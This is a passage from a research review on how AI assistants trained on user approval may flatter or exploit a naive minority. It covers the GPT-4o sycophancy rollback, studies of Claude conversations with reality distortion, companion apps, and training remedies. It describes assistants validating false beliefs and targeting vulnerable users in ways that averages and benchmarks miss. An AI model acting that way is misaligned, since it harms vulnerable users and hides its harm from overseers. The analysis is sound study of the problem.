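Ratings work more like price comparison, because sophisticated users who rate flattery low make it less rewarding to flatter anyone. But those users can still benefit from exploitation through the company's finances. Suppose 100 people use an assistant that costs $1 a month per person to run. Two of them pay $50 a month because it flatters them, which covers the cost for everyone, and the other 98 use it for free. If the two stopped paying, the others might each have to pay a dollar, so they have a small reason to leave things as they are. This benefit comes from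 the company's pricing, not from training on approval.

### What survives when exploitation is targeted

In Armstrong's models, informed and uninformed customers stop affecting each other once sellers can treat them differently. If everyone who compares prices buys online and everyone else buys in a store, competition can push the online price down to cost while the same shops still charge $100 in the store. The number of people who compare prices then makes no difference to store customers. A bank that can recognize careful customers can likewise stop subsidizing their accounts.

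Sophisticated users' ratings protect naive users less when the assistant targets its advice, for the same reason. Among the 10,000 users in the earlier restaurant example, a pooled policy of encouraging everyone would have given bad advice to 9,800 sophisticated users. A targeted policy gave bad advice to only 98 of them, too few for their low ratings to prevent it.

Public complaints also become rarer. Suppose that one in a thousand sophisticated users who receive bad advice posts about it. The pooled policy would lead to about 100 posts for every 100,000 users, and the targeted policy to one. A service with 500 million users would still generate almost 5,000 posts under the targeted policy, but most readers who tried the same question would get a sensible answer and could easily dismiss the posts as flukes or fakes. With a perfect cue, no sophisticated user would receive the bad advice.

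Exploitation that targets naive users can still become public. A relative may read someone's conversations, a naive user may later realize that the advice harmed them, or a researcher may pose as a naive user. But discovery then depends more on luck and usually comes after the harm. Companies can't rely on ordinary tests to catch what people miss, since the published benchmarks described earlier failed to detect a model that had learned to exploit 2% of its users.

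Sophisticated users' reasons to stay silent hold up better. They keep the benefit of a free service as long as the company offers everyone the same plan, even if the assistant singles out naive users in conversation. With targeting, most sophisticated users also get less flattery, as in the earlier model of small doses, so they would conclude from their own experience that the assistant had become more honest.

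### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of users stopping an assistant from flattering people. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It usually tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the result.

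The April update combined the new reward signal from thumbs ratings with changes to the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI saw some cases in which stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

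OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The test group appeared to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that test users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

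Some expert testers had doubts about the ChatGPT update. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told colleagues that the model felt off and, according to three employees, set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not told its hands-on testers to look for it. It had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

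| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is unacceptable and, late at night, changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday, April 28 | It starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | It publishes its first explanation |
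| Friday, May 2 | It publishes a longer account of what went wrong |

Users noticed at once, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, describes a weekend of complaints and screenshots on social media. In one screenshot, the model enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Another user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI was monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback over the same two days, so its accounts don't show how much public criticism influenced the decision.

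The ratings failed to protect anyone before the release. Test users' gains in approval must have outweighed any losses, but OpenAI describes only the overall result. A few enthusiasts could have outweighed a mildly annoyed majority, or most test users could have enjoyed the flattery. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, suggested that people may prefer flattering answers when comparing two side by side, but get tired of flattery when it is everywhere. If so, the same person can reward flattery in a test and complain about it a few days later.

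Sophisticated and naive users largely got the same behavior in this case, because OpenAI was adjusting a single default personality for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The model flattered skeptics too, and anyone who doubted a screenshot could ask ChatGPT a similar question. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a flattering model within days when sophisticated users encounter it, even after ratings and tests have favored it, but not what would have happened if the model had flattered only the people who welcomed it.

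Even when all users received the same flattering model, complaints ended only the most conspicuous flattery, and a milder form remained the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also counted among the overly sycophantic updates. The company did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, although these cases don't establish that a particular version was the cause.

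OpenAI also responded by promising more personalization, including a choice of several default personalities. This may suit people better than a single default. But as an assistant's behavior varies more between users, each user can tell less about how it treats the others.

### Whether awareness protects the user who has it

Sophisticated users can warn others only if they see through the flattery themselves. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues shows why even someone who reasons perfectly can find this hard.

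In each conversation, a user starts out undecided about which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user begins each round by stating an opinion, and the more confident they are in a claim, the more likely they are to state it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. If it replies impartially, it reports one at random, while if it replies sycophantically, it picks or invents evidence that suits the user's stated opinion.

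A naive user assumes every reply is impartial, so each report multiplies the user's odds for the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Once the false claim has received 12 more reports than the true one, the odds are about 130 to 1, and the user is more than 99% certain of something false. A chatbot that is always impartial produces a lead that large in fewer than 1% of conversations. A sycophantic chatbot makes it much more likely, because a user who leans toward the false claim states it more often and so receives more support for it.

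Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence only partly helps. When a user states the false claim, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can still support it with true evidence unless both pieces of evidence favor the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It can therefore support the false claim in 64% of cases, while an impartial chatbot would do so in 40%. Users who trusted the truthful chatbot became certain of false claims significantly more often even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

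In the study by Chandra and colleagues, informed users knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its evidence and had to estimate only how often it was being sycophantic. Fewer than 2% of them became certain of something false, compared with up to half of the naive users. But when the chatbot could invent evidence, informed users still faced a significantly higher risk than with an impartial chatbot if between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk fell because constant agreement is easy to detect.

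For informed users, true but selectively presented evidence was more dangerous than invented evidence, probably because it leaves fewer statistical signs of sycophancy. Selective evidence also weakens the protection that ratings give to others, because a user who checks each statement will find nothing wrong and has no obvious reason to give the answer a thumbs-down.

Skepticism kept informed users from forming a false belief, but it also left them with little of the help they wanted. When the chatbot was highly sycophantic, they learned to disregard it, so on average they ended the conversation almost as undecided as they had begun.

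Real users may notice flattery and still fail to resist it. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but their delusions continued. In other research the paper cites, some people who detected sycophancy became more skeptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. One participant described it as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". Such a user may still give the answer a thumbs-up, so counting everyone who knows about flattery overstates how many people's ratings protect others.

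The simulated users get information only from the chatbot, not from other sources such as friends or a doctor. Users who start with more confidence in the truth end up believing something false less often. The simulation's percentages illustrate how the process works and are not estimates for real people.

### Shoppers without an assistant

People can also become sophisticated by getting help. An AI assistant that cancels unwanted extras lets a shopper avoid the charges for them. But if those charges had been keeping the advertised price low, sellers may raise it, which would make shoppers who don't have an assistant worse off.

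Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car rental market where language models played 200 renters and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80, and made up the difference with two fees. The first was up to $15 for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter could avoid. The second was up to $12 for a preselected add-on, which an assistant could cancel online. Half of the renters then received an assistant. Huang and Xiao also tracked a group who never got one.

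If half the customers stop paying a fee that brings in $10 per rental, sellers need another $5 per rental to break even. Raising the daily rate for everyone would make renters without an assistant pay $5 more. A more detailed forecast, which used fixed rules instead of language models, predicted an increase of $3.60 for them.

With language models in these roles, renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day as long as sellers could not change their prices. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. About $5 of that $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from avoiding taxis, which renters without assistants had to take because they sometimes failed to finish a booking.

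Across 30 simulated markets, renters who never had an assistant paid an average of only $0.40 a day more, with a 95% confidence interval from −$0.60 to +$1.30. They paid $1.70 more in the first ten markets but $0.30 less in the next 20.

The large increase that had been forecast did not occur, because sellers cut both fees as well as raising the daily rate by $4.40. Some dropped the fees altogether. As a result, the share of rentals on which unassisted renters paid for the add-on fell by 30 percentage points. The assistants had made the fees less worthwhile for sellers, which helped renters without an assistant, much as shoppers who compare prices help those who don't.

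Whether unassisted renters gained or lost depended on the sellers. In the version with fixed rules, where unassisted renters had been paying $12.70 a day in fees, they ended up paying $3.60 more. In another version, where a different family of language models played all the roles and fees were low from the start, they saved $4.70. Huang and Xiao found a similar pattern across seven versions of the market, but only these two results were clearly different from zero. Sellers can also block the assistants. When renters could cancel the add-on only by phone, at most 13% of assisted renters canceled in time, compared with 97% normally.

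The simulated renters also behaved unlike real people. They read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas a study of real shoppers found at most 1% opened a software license. Yet the simulated renters canceled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. Prices were also still changing when the simulation ended. The experiment is therefore better evidence that assistants can protect people who don't have one than of how often they would.

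The sellers also could not see who had an assistant, so any seller that dropped a fee had to drop it for everyone. Outside the simulation, a seller might recognize an assistant by how it uses a website. The seller could then waive the fee for assisted customers and keep charging the rest.

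## What has been observed in deployed assistants and their users

The economic models and training experiments lead to five predictions about real assistants. The table pairs each one with a finding that would count against it.

| Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Users approve of some harmful conversations more than of ordinary ones. | Harmful conversations earn average or low ratings. |
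| Harm falls mainly on a few users, and cues about them change the answers they get. | Harm falls evenly on all users, or the assistant ignores the cues. |
| Averages over all users hide the harm. | Average ratings or outcomes visibly worsen when a minority suffers. |
| Harm is more common where users discover it only after rating the answer. | Harm is just as common where users can check an answer at once. |
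| Harm is more common when developers optimize for time or spending instead of ratings. | The choice of measure makes no difference. |

Most people may enjoy flattery, so high approval for harmful conversations would not prove that an assistant exploits a minority. Distinguishing an assistant that targets certain users from one that flatters everyone requires evidence about the cues it responds to and about individual users.

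### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, held between December 12 and 19, 2025, for three problems. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, is the largest study of harm in a deployed assistant. In "reality distortion", the assistant confirms a false or unfounded belief, such as a user's suspicion that the government is following them. In "value judgment distortion", the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In "action distortion", the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

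Language models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model removed conversations where these problems were very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test against human raters, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs, which is a lenient standard on such a short scale. The ratings measure potential harm, because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

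Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Problem or condition | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Severe reality distortion is rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases daily. In most cases of reality distortion, users brought a belief and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude did so without inventing anything, and the users built on its answer.

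Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, and this held across topics. This is the most direct support for the prediction that users approve of some harmful conversations more than ordinary ones.

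But the study compares different conversations, not different answers to the same person. People who ask for validation may be generous raters who would have liked an honest answer just as much. Training responds to *G*, the extra approval a naive user gives when an exploitative answer replaces an honest one. The study can't measure *G* because its data contain only the answer each user received.

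Some of the approval may also be deserved. In one invented conversation from the study, a tired, hungry user with a deadline asks the assistant to decide what to do. One response orders the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The study counts the first response as the problematic one, but a clear instruction may help a hungry person who asked for one.

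### When users noticed the harm

Sharma and colleagues found signs in a few conversations that the harm had already happened. In the December sample, about one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of Claude, and about one in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Users in the second group had often sent a message written by Claude to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

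Users rated conversations below average when they had acted on bad advice or adopted a value judgment that was not their own, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. Most of the users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it.

The low ratings are partly due to the method, because the classifier identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and users who say they regret following the assistant's advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if ratings reflect only the harm users have noticed.

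The problems were most common where users would struggle to check an answer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of them, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. This pattern fits the prediction about delayed harm, but the definitions also make it more likely, because a request to fix a program seldom involves moral judgments or personal decisions.

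### Whether vulnerability acts as a cue

The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Vulnerability here means acute distress, isolation or a major disruption in the user's life. The same was broadly true of users who were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority.

This matches the prediction that harm occurs alongside recognizable cues, but there are other explanations. People in a crisis talk more about relationships and health, where the rates are higher anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 also rated the user's vulnerability and the problem from the same text, so a single misreading could affect both ratings. To show that vulnerability changes Claude's behavior, researchers would have to send it the same question with and without signs of vulnerability.

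The study also can't show whether a few users suffered most of the harm, because it treated each conversation separately. Suppose a million users have 100 conversations each. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, about 76,000 of these conversations would involve severe reality distortion. If those were spread randomly across users, about 73,000 people would have at least one. If they were as concentrated as possible, 760 people would have 100 each.

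Over the year of rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe problem rose, especially after May 2025. Signs of vulnerability also became more common. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings, so the trend is weak evidence about training.

Researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favors distorting answers. They wrote 360 conversations that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each 32 times. Picking the response that the reward model scored highest did not much change the share of distorting answers. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, not just to predict thumbs ratings. The model apparently hadn't learned a strong preference for distortion, but it also did little to prevent it.

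### Flattering and critical advice

Unlike past ratings, experiments can give comparable people different answers to the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more, and they also surveyed 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature.

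The version published in *Science* gives these effects of a sycophantic answer, compared with a critical one.

| Measure | Invented conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts from participants' lives |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of having been right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to the chatbot with similar questions. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

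Few personal traits changed the size of these effects. But the effect on people's judgment was stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective and, in one experiment, among those with a positive attitude toward AI. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in the advice but did not reduce its influence on them.

These results suggest that naive users are more than a small minority when people ask about their own quarrels. If so, there may be no sophisticated majority to protect them, and an assistant could raise its average rating by flattering everyone.

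The experiments compared an answer that endorsed the participant's behavior with one that disapproved of it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral answers, but readers often took them as approval. The experiments therefore don't establish whether talking to an ordinary chatbot leaves people with worse judgment than thinking the matter over alone.

### Advice that moderated people's choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group that received no advice and reached a much more reassuring result. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists often study. These included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, and how much tax an imaginary person owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after a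 chat of up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. One chatbot behaved much like an ordinary commercial assistant, while the other was instructed to make people feel confident about their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for a forecast, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

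A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since someone who wants to give a stranger all $3 has no reason to move toward the average. But in tasks with a correct answer, the chat also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, probably because even a one-sided adviser supplied facts and objections they had not considered.

The second, sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely than the ordinary one to mention an argument that supported the participant, and it moderated participants' choices less. But it did not push people significantly further apart than they were without a chat.

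Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though this last result was weak. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than others, so they did not appear easier to mislead.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. If competition for approval were steadily making assistants more flattering, we would expect an upward trend. But the messages covered only the 30 decisions and came from users with no history, so the comparison can't rule out a trend in how models respond to delusional beliefs or to users with a long history.

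These results probably differ from those of Cheng and colleagues because both the comparison and the subject were different. An assistant can explain how stock funds work, but in a quarrel it hears only one side and has few facts to add. The same sycophantic assistant may therefore give a user good advice about investments and bad advice about a quarrel with a sister.

### How much flattery people want

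People in one study preferred flattery to criticism, and people in the other did not want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot gives. Both results make sense if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then levels off or falls.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave four versions of one OpenAI model a standard test in which a simulated user keeps arguing for a wrong answer. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. By the end, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

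Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the versions. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

A model that gave in to almost any pressure received about the same approval as one that gave in much less often. If the same holds in training, ratings would discourage a developer from making the ordinary model more candid but do little to stop it from becoming less accurate. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences in approval. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement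 itself.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The neutral chatbot was less affirming than an ordinary one because a second step removed validating language from its answers, so the result is compatible with people being satisfied with the amount of flattery they already get from ordinary chatbots.

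Almost half of the participants chose one of the other two chatbots. An assistant that could recognize these people would earn more approval by flattering only the other participants. This would be exploitative only if the flattery harmed those who liked it.

### Effects over three weeks

Harm has little time to appear in a single conversation, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They assigned each person to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters where thoughtless encouragement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

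Throughout the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

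The loss of satisfaction therefore appeared outside the conversations and did not lower the conversations' ratings, as the prediction about delayed harm suggests. But the loss was small, and satisfaction was not one of the study's main outcomes. The chatbots didn't differ in their effect on people's emotional well-being. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the loss would grow or fade.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice were no more affected than others. This seems to count against the prediction that harm falls on a few people.

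However, everyone in the sycophantic group used a chatbot with the same instructions, and it remembered nothing between conversations. The experiment could show whether some people react more strongly to similar treatment, but not whether an assistant trained on approval would treat those people differently. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't test this either, because the researchers decided how sycophantic each chatbot would be.

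### How a good average can hide harm to a few

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chat narrowed the gap between opposing groups by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Suppose it narrowed the gap by 0.25 among 98% of participants but widened it by 1.25 among the other 2%. The average would then be

0.98 × 0.25 − 0.02 × 1.25 = 0.22.

The published average is therefore compatible with a large effect in the wrong direction on 30 of the 1,500 participants, though there is no evidence that such a group existed.

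Comparing people by a trait such as agreeableness may not reveal the naive minority either. If 3% of the more agreeable half and 1% of the less agreeable half were naive, the effects above would produce an average narrowing of 0.205 in the more agreeable half and 0.235 in the other. A study of this size could not reliably detect so small a difference, so agreeableness would appear not to matter.

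Average ratings have the same weakness. Signs of severe vulnerability appear in about one in 300 Claude conversations. If a new version raised approval by ten percentage points in those conversations and changed nothing else, overall approval would rise by 0.03 points. Chance alone would typically produce about twice that difference between two versions with a million ratings each.

A better analysis would identify naive users before the experiment begins. Researchers could show people answers whose quality is known and record who rates the bad ones highly. Selecting the people who did worst after talking to the assistant would not be enough, since some of them would have done badly anyway. The rating test would also have to cover the same subject as the experiment, since naivety depends on the situation.

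The next step would be to randomly assign naive and sophisticated users to an assistant with access to their history, the same assistant without it, or no assistant. If the policy is targeted, naive users would get exploitative answers more often from the assistant with access to their history than from the one without it, while sophisticated users would get them equally often or less often. Researchers would also have to collect ratings twice, right after the conversation and again when people know how things turned out.

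Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each. A study with three groups of naive users would therefore need about 1,200 of them, and if only 2% of people are naive, researchers would have to test about 60,000 people to find them. A company with millions of users could do this far more easily than a university.

### Vulnerable users and companion apps

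Some people use chatbots as friends or romantic partners, which is the main service of apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Users of these apps reveal a lot about themselves and may have few other people to ask for advice, so harm to vulnerable people might be most visible there.

Much of what is known about the most serious harm comes from individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 real-world reports. Such a collection can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often, because it leaves out similar users who weren't harmed.

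Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, looked for differences in how chatbots treat different users. They analyzed conversations donated by 47 Character.AI users and 45 Replika users, and conversations between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks. GPT-4.1 could remember earlier sessions. The researchers used a language model to sort each user's messages into types, such as distress or a statement of belief, and each reply into types such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. The users also answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness.

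The results for people with high scores on these questionnaires varied between chatbots:

- GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask them a follow-up question when they described distress caused by outside events.
- Replika was 26 points more likely to ask them a follow-up question about inner distress, and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs.
- Character.AI showed no clear difference in its replies to distress.

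Replika's lower rate of agreement is the opposite of what one would expect if it had learned to flatter vulnerable people. However, Character.AI showed some sign of treating users differently when they felt strongly attached to their chatbot. When these users described distress caused by outside events, it was 22 points more likely to validate their feelings than with less attached users.

Chu and colleagues call all these comparisons exploratory because some groups were very small. Only five differences between groups survived their strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and all five concerned the topic of conversation, not the user's mental health or attachment. The differences could also reflect how people wrote, and the study did not measure whether users approved of the replies or were harmed by them. The study gives some reason to think that chatbots treat users differently,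 but not that they single out naive users.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its chance of asking a follow-up question when a user described inner distress fell by about eight points a week. It set more boundaries and referred people to outside help more often, but rarely challenged what they said. This may have made it less supportive, but a chatbot that had learned to keep vulnerable people talking would probably behave differently.

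### Predictions that still need a direct test

None of these studies shows that a deployed assistant learned from ratings to give exploitative answers to a naive minority. The experiment in which a model learned to exploit 2% of its users relied on simulated people. For real assistants, there is evidence that users approve of some harmful conversations, and separate evidence that answers vary with the information a model has about a user. Connecting these findings would require data on the same users' histories, the answers they received, their ratings and their later outcomes.

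Only the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues has tested delayed harm directly, and its setting was narrow. Researchers could run a similar experiment with a deployed assistant by asking a random group of users to rate advice a month after receiving it, training one model on those ratings and another on immediate ones, and comparing the results.

The prediction about time and spending has the least evidence. Research cited by Chu and colleagues found that companion apps used emotional tactics as people ended a conversation. Those tactics could keep people talking, but their use doesn't show whether training on time spent produced them, or whether they work mainly on a few users. Comparing companion apps with general assistants can't answer these questions, because the products differ in their models, instructions and users. A clean test would train separate copies of one model on ratings,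 time spent and money paid, respectively, then measure how each affects naive and sophisticated users.

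## Which changes to objectives, data or rules would help

Exploitation raises approval under a pooled policy if α*G* > (1 − α)*L*, and under a targeted policy if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. A remedy must change one of these quantities or replace approval as the reward. Some proposed remedies change the quantities in a direction that favors exploitation.

### When protecting a minority backfires

Training on average approval can make answers worse for a small group. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves this for a change that improves answers by Δ for most users and worsens them by Δ for a minority that makes up a fraction ε of users. The average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so training makes the change whenever the minority is less than half of users. Training on a max-min objective, which maximizes the approval of the least satisfied group, does not make the change if the minority was already less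 satisfied.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that sorts users into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and updates the policy at each step to raise the reward of whichever group's is lowest. In one test with two simulated groups of equal size, an assistant trained on a single reward model beat the original model in 56% of comparisons judged by one group's preferences and 52% judged by the other's. The max-min assistant beat it in 57.5% and 60%, respectively. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the single-reward assistant beat the original model in 45% of comparisons judged by the smaller group's preferences.

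Max-min training would help the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, because their ratings reflect what serves them. In the restaurant example, it would hurt the naive users. If the assistant warns everyone, the least satisfied group is the naive users, with 20% approval. If it encourages everyone, the least satisfied group is the sophisticated users, with 30%. Max-min training therefore rewards encouragement. If the assistant can also mix the two answers, it encourages 55% of the time, which gives both groups about 53% approval. The naive share α does not affect this result, so it would be the same with one naive user in a million.

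Giving naive users extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. The table assumes 2% of users are naive and uses the earlier models of full encouragement and of flattery in small doses.

| Weight of each naive user | Naive users' share of the total weight | Change in weighted approval from encouraging everyone | Best strength of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.478 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 17% | −0.314 | 0.19 |
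| 49 (both groups count equally) | 50% | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 67% | +0.238 | 0.74 |

Full encouragement becomes worthwhile only once the weight passes 41, but a weight of 10 already makes the optimal level of flattery more than eight times as high. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes an objective with adjustable weights and a parameter that moves it toward max-min. The weights can meet a subgroup's needs with the smallest possible loss of average utility, but someone first has to establish that the subgroup has those needs.

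Methods that infer groups from people's choices can't establish this, since people who share a mistake form a group as readily as people who share a need. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for a set of policies that includes the best one for each hidden group. The method goes through the recorded choices in random order, discarding candidate policies that disagree with a choice, until one remains. Different orders keep candidates that suit different people. A developer can then use a few examples to pick a policy that fits a new user. For a naive user that policy is the encouraging one, so the method raises *p*.

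A rule can also tie a group's influence to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In the strictest version, the probability of the group's favorite answer can't exceed the group's share of the population. If 2% of users are naive, the assistant could encourage people at most 2% of the time. But if a developer applied the rule separately to users who show the cue, 65% of whom are naive, the limit would be 65%.

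Max-min training protects naive users only if it measures their welfare rather than their approval. One unsolved problem listed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* is how to protect minority values without enabling targeted manipulation of subgroups.

### Learning how much ratings vary

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how hidden context distorts an ordinary reward model, propose a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Their distributional preference learning can, for example, estimate a mean and a variance. It also yields a measure of how much of the variation the answers themselves explain:

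*r*² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance around them).

The test used human choices, some based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the model's input didn't include which was which. The *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The drop showed that something outside the model's input was affecting the choices.

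A developer can use the range of scores by maximizing a low point in it, such as the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. With this cautious rule, one version of the model preferred a harmful answer on 13% of trick prompts, down from 32%, and was no worse at judging helpfulness.

The same rule can harm naive users. Suppose the model has learned everyone's approval in the restaurant example. The warning scores 0.2 with the naive 2% and 0.8 with the rest, so its 1% point is 0.2. Encouragement scores 0.3 with the sophisticated majority, so its 1% point is 0.3. A very cautious developer who compares the answers at the 1% point would therefore choose encouragement, the exploitative answer. At the 5% point, the warning would win by 0.8 to 0.3.

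The width of the range does not show which answer is exploitative either, since the standard deviation is 0.08 for the warning and 0.07 for encouragement. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people examine the answers whose ratings vary most, and warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Used this way, the method leaves α, *G* and *L* unchanged but helps a developer choose which answers to examine. It still won't show whether the same users are unhappy each time because, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out, it doesn't track who gave which rating.

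### Penalizing agreement with false beliefs

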